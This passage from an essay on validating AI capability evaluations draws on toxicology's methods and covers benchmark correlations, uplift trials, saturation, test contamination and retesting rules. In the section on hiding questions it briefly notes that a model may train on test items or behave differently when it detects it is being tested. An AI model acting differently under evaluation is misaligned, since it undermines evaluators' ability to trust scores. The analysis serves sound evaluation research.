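Recent results are very similar. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models on 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both papers used results from the company Artificial Analysis,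 so their findings are not entirely independent.

A general factor may be a real ability and not just a statistical nuisance. If so, many benchmarks would measure it decently but be poor evidence for the specific abilities they are named after. To justify a benchmark's name, evaluators need to show that its scores follow a different pattern from scores on other benchmarks.

To check whether benchmarks measure distinct capabilities, evaluators can start by removing the general trend of improvement over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models on five benchmarks by subtracting the improvement expected from each model's release date. The main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.86, while those on school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated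 at only 0.47. This is some discriminant evidence, though 19 models is a very small sample.

Krakauer also subtracts the main component itself and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, which the paper treats as a sign of specialisation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the main component. What is left of each model's scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above average on one benchmark has to be below average on others. With five benchmarks, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that the paper reports.

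Zhu ran a different test on four "economic" benchmarks, which are supposed to represent paid professional work. If these benchmarks measure something distinct, they should form a separate factor after adjustment for release date. They did not form one, at least under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven. A single average of those scores explained 77% of the variance in models held out of the fitting, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that fitted best, although it reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, so the result suggests that a single average misses something about the models, but not that the economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. As Zhu acknowledges, a sharper test would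 have left out all four economic benchmarks at once.

Experiments could provide stronger evidence than correlations. A developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data included virology. If the copy trained without virology scored much lower on the virology quiz but about the same on other tests, the quiz would have to be measuring something more specific than general ability. Psychologists can't do this with people. Training two copies of a large model would be expensive, but a developer could use a small model or retrain an existing one on extra virology material.

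Toxicologists have a similar problem with cell death. A chemical that kills cells will change almost any reading taken from them, so many protocols also measure cell survival and disregard readings from samples in which too many cells have died. An AI evaluator could likewise report how far a model's virology score is above or below what its general scores predict. This would help show what the quiz measures, but the original score would still matter for safety, because skill in virology is no less dangerous when it comes from general ability.

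## What outcome can a capability score be checked against?

The best available check on a dangerous-capability score so far is to measure how much the AI system helps people with a harmless version of the dangerous task. Researchers have run few such trials, and the largest one in a biology laboratory had too few successes to support firm conclusions. Toxicologists have far more outcome data, but much of it comes from rabbits, whose reactions can differ from people's and from one rabbit to another.

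### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Toxicologists measure predictive capacity by comparing a test's results with reference data. When a test sorts chemicals into two classes, each comparison has four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each outcome occurs for the invented test described earlier, with 50 irritants and 50 harmless chemicals.

| | Irritant in the reference data | Harmless in the reference data |
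|---|---|---|
| **Test result: irritant** | 40 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) |
| **Test result: harmless** | 10 (false negatives) | 35 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of irritants that the test identifies, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless chemicals that it clears, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Accuracy is the share of all chemicals that it classifies correctly, here 75%. Toxicologists report sensitivity and specificity together because a perfect figure for just one of them is easy to get. A test that classified every chemical as an irritant would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

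An AI evaluator could draw up the same table. The rows would separate AI systems that scored above a cutoff from those that scored below it, and the columns would separate systems that make an attack easier from those that don't. Evaluators have plenty of scores, but they rarely know which column a system belongs in.

### Rabbits as a reference

The reference data toxicologists use to check new tests are less solid than they look. For irritation, the usual reference is the Draize test, in which technicians apply a chemical to a rabbit's skin or eye and score the visible damage. Raabe, Costin and colleagues (2024), in *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests*, explain that validators compare new tests with rabbit results because enough human data are rarely available. The published sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of most alternatives therefore don't directly show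 how well they predict irritation in people. The use of human data has long been disputed. According to the OECD, many participants at a 2002 Stockholm conference on the draft of what became Guidance Document 34 thought that it had not properly covered some subjects, and the use of human data was one of the two most controversial of these.

Human data, where they exist, can differ considerably from animal results. *Review of skin irritation/corrosion Hazards on the basis of human data* compares rabbit results with those of a patch test on volunteers. The rabbit tests classified more than half of the chemicals as irritants, and the human test only about 20%. Even if the rabbit tests identified every human irritant, the two methods would disagree on about 30% of the chemicals. The human figure also depends on a convention, because the patch test compares each person's reaction to a chemical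 with their reaction to a detergent. But a new test that predicted these human results perfectly would appear to miss more than half of the irritants if toxicologists checked it against the rabbit results.

Repeated rabbit tests of the same substance can also give different results. Companies that register chemicals in Europe have often submitted several eye tests of one substance, and Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, used those records to measure how often results repeat. They could classify at least two results for 491 substances. After a non-irritant result, another test gave the same result 94% of the time, compared with about 74% after a severe irritant result. Another 10% of retests after a severe result came out as non-irritant. After a milder positive result, the most likely outcome of another test was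 "non-irritant". Of 86 retested substances with at least one result in the mildest irritant class, 77 also had a non-irritant result.

The data behind these figures are untidy because the tests took place in different laboratories, and about a fifth of the eye records that Luechtefeld and colleagues collected used results from other substances instead of new experiments. Most of the substances were also non-irritants, so the 94% is less impressive, since even a fairly poor test would often repeat the most common result.

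*Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* (Rooney and colleagues, 2021) draws on 2,624 rabbit tests of 990 substances. Mild and moderate results each had less than a 50% chance of recurring when the substance was retested. Substances with at least one moderate result came out as mild or non-irritant at least 40% of the time.

An earlier poster by Rooney, Choksi and colleagues (2020), *Variability in the Rabbit Skin Irritation Assay*, shows the pattern in more detail. It covers 1,079 tests of 432 chemicals, excluding tests that departed from accepted methods. Each row of the table shows, for chemicals with at least one result in a given class, how all their results were distributed across the classes.

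| At least one result in this class | Corrosive | Moderate | Mild | Non-irritant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosive | **86.3%** | 4.2% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 14.1% | **44.9%** | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Mild | 6.8% | 5.2% | **53.6%** | 34.4% |
| Non-irritant | 0.9% | 2.0% | 9.0% | **88.1%** |

Even these figures slightly overstate how often repeat tests agree, because the calculation includes the result that put a chemical in the row. A chemical with one corrosive result and one mild result therefore counts as 50% agreement, although its two tests disagreed. The poster gives enough detail to correct this for the 105 corrosive chemicals, which had 251 results, 217 of them corrosive. Removing one corrosive result for each chemical lowers the agreement from 86% to 77% (112 of 146 results).

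Agreement improves with only two classes. When the researchers counted corrosive and moderate results as irritant, and mild and non-irritant results as non-irritant, an irritant result repeated 81.5% of the time and a non-irritant one 95.0% of the time, by the same generous calculation.

This changes how to interpret the skin test's poor results on agrochemical formulations. Raabe and colleagues report that low agreement with rabbit results, especially for mild to moderate irritants, is one reason the pesticide sector has been slow to adopt such tests. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the rabbit test, but we can't tell how much without human data on those formulations. Raabe and several co-authors work for organisations that promote non-animal methods.

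### What a flawed reference does to a perfect test

Suppose reference data put each chemical in the right class 90% of the time. A perfect test would appear 90% accurate, because it would disagree with the reference whenever the reference was wrong. Two references of this quality with independent errors would both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A regulator who required 85% agreement would be requiring a new test to match the reference more often than a second reference of the same quality would.

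Errors that a new test shares with the reference test are harder to deal with. A test that made all the same mistakes as the reference would appear to be 100% accurate, and would score higher than a test that made no mistakes. Choosing tests by their agreement with rabbit results therefore favours tests that repeat the rabbit test's errors.

Some toxicologists have used variability in the rabbits' responses to set targets for new tests. *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation* resampled old rabbit data for this purpose. It estimated at least an 11% chance that a chemical in the most serious class could have been placed in the next class down, and about a 12% chance that a chemical in that next class could have gone unclassified.

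The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are wary of this approach. Their *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) recommends that the Environmental Protection Agency not derive one threshold of acceptable variability from animal studies, and not use animal tests as the only factor in deciding whether a new method is valid. The committee recommends judging new methods mainly on their own repeatability, robustness and applicability domain, and on their value for protecting health. It found that animal tests can generally identify human hazards such as cancer, but do less well with developmental neurotoxicity. It also found very few high-quality reviews of how well animal and human results agree.

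Van der Zalm and colleagues take a slightly different view, that a new test need not be more reproducible than the animal test it replaces. Their standard is fair to the new test, but it could let a regulator replace one poor test with another. The National Academies' standard avoids this but requires a harder judgement from the regulator. AI evaluators have no established test to replace, so they will need something like the National Academies' standard.

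### Correcting for unreliability

Many AI outcomes are quantities and not classes, such as how much faster people finish a task, so evaluators would look for a correlation between scores and outcomes. Noise in either one makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists can calculate the effect from the reliability of each measure, in their sense of the share of variance that comes from real differences:

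**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)**

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.48, or about 0.62. Evaluators who saw only the 0.62 might conclude that the test was mediocre, even though noise caused most of the shortfall. If they know the reliabilities, they can divide the observed correlation by √0.48 to recover the true one.

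This correction is easy to get wrong. If the evaluators estimated the outcome's reliability at 0.4 instead of 0.6, they would calculate a true correlation of 1.10, which is impossible. The corrected figure also describes a test without noise, but a regulator has to act on the noisy score. To judge how useful that score is, evaluators should correct only for noise in the outcome, which gives about 0.8.

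### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The largest uplift study in a biology laboratory so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models help inexperienced people with the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Earlier studies in real laboratories were rare and involved either at most ten people or only short tasks. Most published work with human participants had looked at written plans or finding information.

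The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

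Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5% and was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they fitted a model that combined evidence from all five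 tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

These are modest effects for models that did very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). The trial team chose the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI seems to help novices much more when the outcome is a written or computer-based test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific backgrounds and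 programming experience. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

### Did the quiz overstate the capability, or did the trial miss it?

One explanation is that written tests overstate how useful a model is to a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

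The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. Despite four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use might not have closed the gap.

The other explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a similar trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

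Better evidence comes from the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) traces where people in the AI group went wrong in the DNA task. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to work out on a computer which pieces to use. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 finished the task, so a lack of lab skills seemed to have stopped most of them.

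Laboratory notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% if the denominator is 56. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%", because those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. They also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

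This supports parts of both explanations. The trial probably understates what current models can do for a novice. But the 2025 models made mistakes on a computer-based task despite their high virology scores, so the scores were a poor guide even to the work that comes before the lab. A benchmark of the missing computer-based step might have predicted the trial's result better than the virology quiz did.

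In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Researchers have moved faster with software. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which further trains an AI model, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

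The pilot measures the difference between two models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. But its design could help researchers test whether scores correlate with uplift, which requires outcomes for many models. Even a perfect version of the Active Site trial would produce only one outcome for all its models together, because participants could switch between models from three companies. Eight-hour tasks are short enough for researchers to repeat with a series of models and then check whether uplift on these tasks predicts uplift in a few long trials.

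Comparing AI systems with decisions that experts have already made takes fewer resources. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

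These are realistic decisions, but the laboratory's choice is another imperfect reference. Scientists may have chosen an experiment because the equipment was free that week, and an agent that proposed a better experiment would lose points.

### Evidence from software work

Software developers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can compare AI's effect on the amount of code with its effect on the finished product. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

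Tests of coding ability may exaggerate what AI can do to some extent. Maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes for METR would have rejected about half of them, even though the changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If much of the additional code that developers write with AI is poor, they can write a lot more code without having much more to release.

But releases would lag behind coding activity even if all the code were good. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work on a release and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while the rest, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to customers, takes as long as before. The team would produce only 30% more releases. This calculation is crude, since more activity is not the same as faster work, but it shows that a test can measure coding ability correctly and still predict output poorly if output depends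 mostly on something else.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses an outcome between these two. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them into the code. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in a comparison that Anthropic published. A merge decision reflects faults that automated tests miss, such as working code that nobody would want to maintain. It does not show whether users benefit from the change, and maintainers can be wrong or disagree.

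Evaluators can also give AI models real work and ask whether the employer would accept it. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that score highest on Epoch's capabilities index. This suggests that a high position on the index is not enough to predict acceptable work at Epoch. The result doesn't show whether the index ranks models in the right order for such work, because all six models fell below the standard and a pass mark doesn't distinguish between models that fail.

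The companies that develop AI have some of the best evidence about real work, but outsiders may not be able to check it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a benchmark predicts such a speed-up would have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

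### Harm that nobody may cause

Governments most want to predict a harm that researchers must never cause. Toxicologists have the same difficulty, but they can get closer to the harm. They can test a mild irritant on a volunteer's skin because the damage heals, and they have used animals to study worse effects. AI evaluators can't ask novices to make a dangerous virus to see whether a model helps.

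They use a harmless substitute instead, as Active Site did, which introduces further gaps. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not require participants to combine them into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from the trial that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project of this kind on their own. They also advise against using the results as a worst-case estimate. A capable group might have more experience, better tools and more than eight weeks.

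Evaluators can learn little about the accuracy of a score from real incidents, although using them would avoid the need for a substitute outcome. Serious attacks are rare, and investigators may never find out whether the attackers used AI or whether it made any difference. If a model has not been linked to any incidents, it may be incapable, its safeguards may work, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Incidents are more useful for common harms such as fraud, where there are enough cases to compare.

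Another substitute is expert opinion about how a trial result relates to the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's answers.

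A forecast like this at least makes explicit an assumption that developers otherwise leave to judgement when they turn a score into a risk rating. But there is some reason to doubt its accuracy. Experts and skilled forecasters also predicted the results of the original trial, expecting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. Researchers could discover that error within months by running the trial, whereas they may never be able to check the forecast about outbreaks.

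## Why can a new AI model strain a test more than a new chemical does?

Toxicologists routinely test new chemicals with old methods, so constant change in AI models is not enough to make AI evaluations invalid. When a company invents a solvent, nobody has to revalidate the skin irritation test if validators have already shown that it works on that kind of chemical. The solvent is then inside the test's applicability domain, and the original validation still counts. An AI evaluator could make the same argument about a new model.

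The argument only works if the evaluator knows what the new model is and has reason to think it falls inside the domain. Both are harder to establish for an AI model than for a chemical. A company can change an AI system without telling anyone, new models are often more capable than any the evaluator has tested, and a model may have been trained on the test questions.

### What is the test item?

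Chemists can measure a chemical's structure and purity. The OECD advises validators to use chemicals of the highest available purity, or at least of known composition, and to give every laboratory the same batch where possible. The chemicals should also be stable enough to last the whole study. A laboratory repeating the test years later can usually buy the chemical again and check that it is the same.

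An AI model that anyone can download comes close to this. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, and two evaluators can easily check that their files are identical. But many people use AI through a company's service, which combines the weights with instructions, tools and safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The company can change any of these without renaming the product.

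The same weights can perform differently as part of another system. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, and ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for Astra. Ten problems are too few to show how large the difference is, but anyone who reports a score for GPT-6 Astra needs to say which system they tested.

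Two systems can also get the same score in different ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two tests of GPT-5 Pro on very hard mathematics problems, one through the web app and one through the programming interface. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. The test setups differed, so the two systems may have had different strengths, but each was run only once, so chance could also explain the difference.

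In *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast by Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug together with a schedule and method for taking it. An AI evaluator could similarly attach each score to a model version, its instructions, tools and safeguards, and the date of the test.

The purpose of the test determines which of these details matter. Someone who steals a model's weights can ignore the company's filters, so evaluators worried about theft should test the model without the filters. Their results would still apply after the company updated a filter, but perhaps not after it retrained the model. Evaluators who want to know what the public can do with the service have to test it with the filters on, and any update could change the results.

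### Models that outgrow the test

The OECD wants the reference data for a replacement test to cover strong, moderate, weak and negative responses. A new chemical will probably fall within that range, because chemists rarely try to increase properties such as irritancy. AI developers, however, try to make each model more capable than the last, so a new model may be much more capable than any on which evaluators have tried the test.

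FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI gave GPT-5 Pro, shows how quickly this can happen. It started with 50 problems, mostly written by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer software can check. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

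The 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Even if the next model were much better at mathematics, it could solve only one more of them.

Stronger models also make a test's errors more important. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Such errors hardly matter when the best model solves 5% of the problems, but they matter a lot near the top of the scale, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. QbitAI reports that OpenAI noticed the errors while testing its models, and that Epoch then used two AI models to pick out suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. A test can therefore work well enough for weak models but not for strong ones, even though nobody has changed it.

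Greater ability may also change what a right answer is evidence of. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier AI models found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. If weaker models earned some of their points through shortcuts, those points were evidence of a different ability than Astra's were.

Saturation isn't always a problem. The reading in the skin test can't fall below zero living cells, so the test can't rank the strongest irritants, but regulators only want to know whether the reading is above or below 50%. Similarly, if evaluators had set a danger threshold of 60% on an AI test, a score of 97.6% would clearly exceed it. Saturation would become a problem if they later wanted a higher threshold, or if, like Meta and Reflection AI, they judged risk by comparing models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 100%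 on the security test ExploitBench. That is good evidence that the model can do what ExploitBench measures, but it doesn't show how much more the model can do.

A test can also be too hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Two of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had scored 83.0% and 90.2% on Tier 4. They may still have some of the relevant ability, since every failed attempt ran out of budget. Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups.

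The applicability domain of an AI evaluation therefore needs upper and lower limits of ability as well as a list of the kinds of system it covers. For example, evaluators could say they have shown that a test separates models scoring between 10% and 85%, and that they make no claim about differences outside that range.

### Hiding the questions from the model

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may have trained on a test's questions, as several models apparently had for some problems in SWE-bench Verified. It may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

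Toxicologists use coded samples for a different reason, to keep technicians' expectations from influencing the results. When the chemicals are hazardous, laboratories can keep the safety information in sealed envelopes, and the OECD wants a written explanation for every envelope that staff open. Secret tasks keep the test's content from the model being tested, but they don't prevent evaluators' expectations from influencing the results.

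An AI evaluation may need both kinds of blinding, and First Proof came close to having both. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. After the grading, the project released its complete record, including the problems and human solutions, so it can't reuse those problems as a secret test and plans a new batch for January 2027. New problems make progress harder to measure. ProofCouncil solved two more problems in October than in the previous batch, but the October problems may have been easier.

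Evaluators can check for leaks if they know which questions a developer has seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, before the June revision, had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. A model that had trained on OpenAI's share should do better on it. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse, solving 18% of those problems and 50% of the withheld ones. From this result, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports no evidence of over-fitting. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of OpenAI's share and 55% of the withheld problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

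These comparisons are reassuring but not conclusive. If the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch kept are easier than the other 28, that could hide some benefit OpenAI's models got from having seen the 28. Epoch could check by running other companies' models on both sets. If the gap between their scores on the two sets were much larger than it was for OpenAI's models, OpenAI's models might have had help with the 28.

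Government is starting to offer secret tests too. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer models for testing on unseen data. Other organisations supply the datasets and tasks, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with their uncertainty. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, but the programme began with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), so they have little to do with weapons or hacking. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

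Secrecy can also become less effective as a test is reused. A developer who submits successive versions of a model can learn from the scores which changes help, even without seeing the questions. And when an evaluator sends secret questions to a model on its developer's servers, the questions stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them.

The Erdős problems avoid this difficulty for a while, because a model whose training data ended before August 2026 can't have learned a solution that nobody knew. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ended, and compare all models on the rest. The easier problems will probably be solved and left out first, so a test that is already too hard for most models will become even harder.

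### A valid test can give an invalid score

Toxicologists have faced a similar problem with structure–activity models, computer models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), regulators judge separately whether a model is valid and whether a particular prediction is acceptable. The OECD separated these judgements because experience had shown that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. A structure–activity model is a test method, so its equivalent in AI evaluation is the benchmark, not the AI system.

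Regulators can assess a structure–activity model once for a given purpose and reuse that assessment, but they have to check each prediction. The OECD has four principles for this check, and the AI versions in the table are inferences from them.

| Principle for a prediction | Equivalent question about an AI score | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The input is correct | Did the evaluators test the system they meant to test? | They tested a pre-release version and the company released a different one |
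| The substance is within the applicability domain | Is the system similar enough to those on which the benchmark has worked? | The system scores close to the maximum |
| The prediction is reliable | Would the score repeat, and does it fit the other evidence? | The model had memorised the answers |
| The outcome suits the regulatory purpose | Does the score help with the decision? | The test measures knowledge, but the decision depends on how much the system helps novices |

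A virology quiz could therefore be a valid test for nine models and give an invalid score for a tenth that had trained on its questions. Evaluators could still keep the other nine scores, but the quiz's good record with those models would not be a reason to trust the tenth score.

Toxicologists also have to guard against leaked answers, but in toxicology the answers leak into the test method rather than the chemical being tested. The OECD warns that a structure–activity model will probably look more accurate than it is if developers build it using the chemicals they had set aside to check it.

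The OECD says regulators should normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the domain. If the chemical is near the boundary, or its position is unclear, the OECD allows that the prediction may still be good enough for some purposes, depending on the other evidence for its reliability.

Negative predictions need particular care. Some structure–activity models check a molecule for fragments that toxicologists have linked to harm. If a model finds none, the chemical may be harmless, or may contain a harmful fragment that the model doesn't cover. A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mislead evaluators in the same way. For example, a test designed for a single chatbot might not reveal what a large team of agents running on the same weights could do.

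### When does a changed system need retesting?

Companies change their AI systems too often for evaluators to repeat every test after each change. The FDA has the same problem with medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers generally have to apply to the FDA again when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*.

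The FDA also offers them an alternative, described in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can include a plan in its original application that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it reaches a stated accuracy on separate images.

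*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission.

Rules for general-purpose AI have focused more on when to reassess a model than on approving particular changes in advance. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as published in 2025, developers update their report on a model's risks if they have reason to think their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more computing power might give them such a reason by materially changing what the model can do. Developers also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

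Anthropic used a more numerical trigger in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.

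A developer can apply a numerical trigger without much argument, but the trigger could miss a gain like ProofCouncil's, which came from the software around the model rather than from more training. The EU's trigger covers new tools, but the developer must first notice that the model's abilities have changed, which may require some of the testing that the trigger is supposed to prompt.

A change plan like the FDA's could work for small, frequent changes to an AI service, such as a new filter or a cheaper way of running the model. The developer would agree in advance on a short set of tests and how far the results could move before a full retest. Such a plan would work much less well for a new generation of models, because a medical device has a stated use, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model can't list in advance everything the next one will be able to do.

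Outsiders could look for unannounced changes to a model by running the same short test every week, perhaps also running it on a frozen model to check whether the test itself had drifted.

Small changes can also add up. If a company could skip the full retest whenever a score rose by less than two points over the previous version, ten updates could raise the score by almost 20 points without triggering one. The company can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully assessed, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did.

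## What could do the work of reference chemicals?

AI evaluators have no single replacement for reference chemicals, but AI models that anyone can download and keep unchanged could serve some of the same purposes. A new team could use them to check that it runs a test properly, and evaluators could use them to compare scores from the old and new versions of a test. Evaluators can't yet use them to show that a test measures danger accurately, because researchers have hardly measured what these models enable people to do in practice.

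### How toxicologists use reference chemicals

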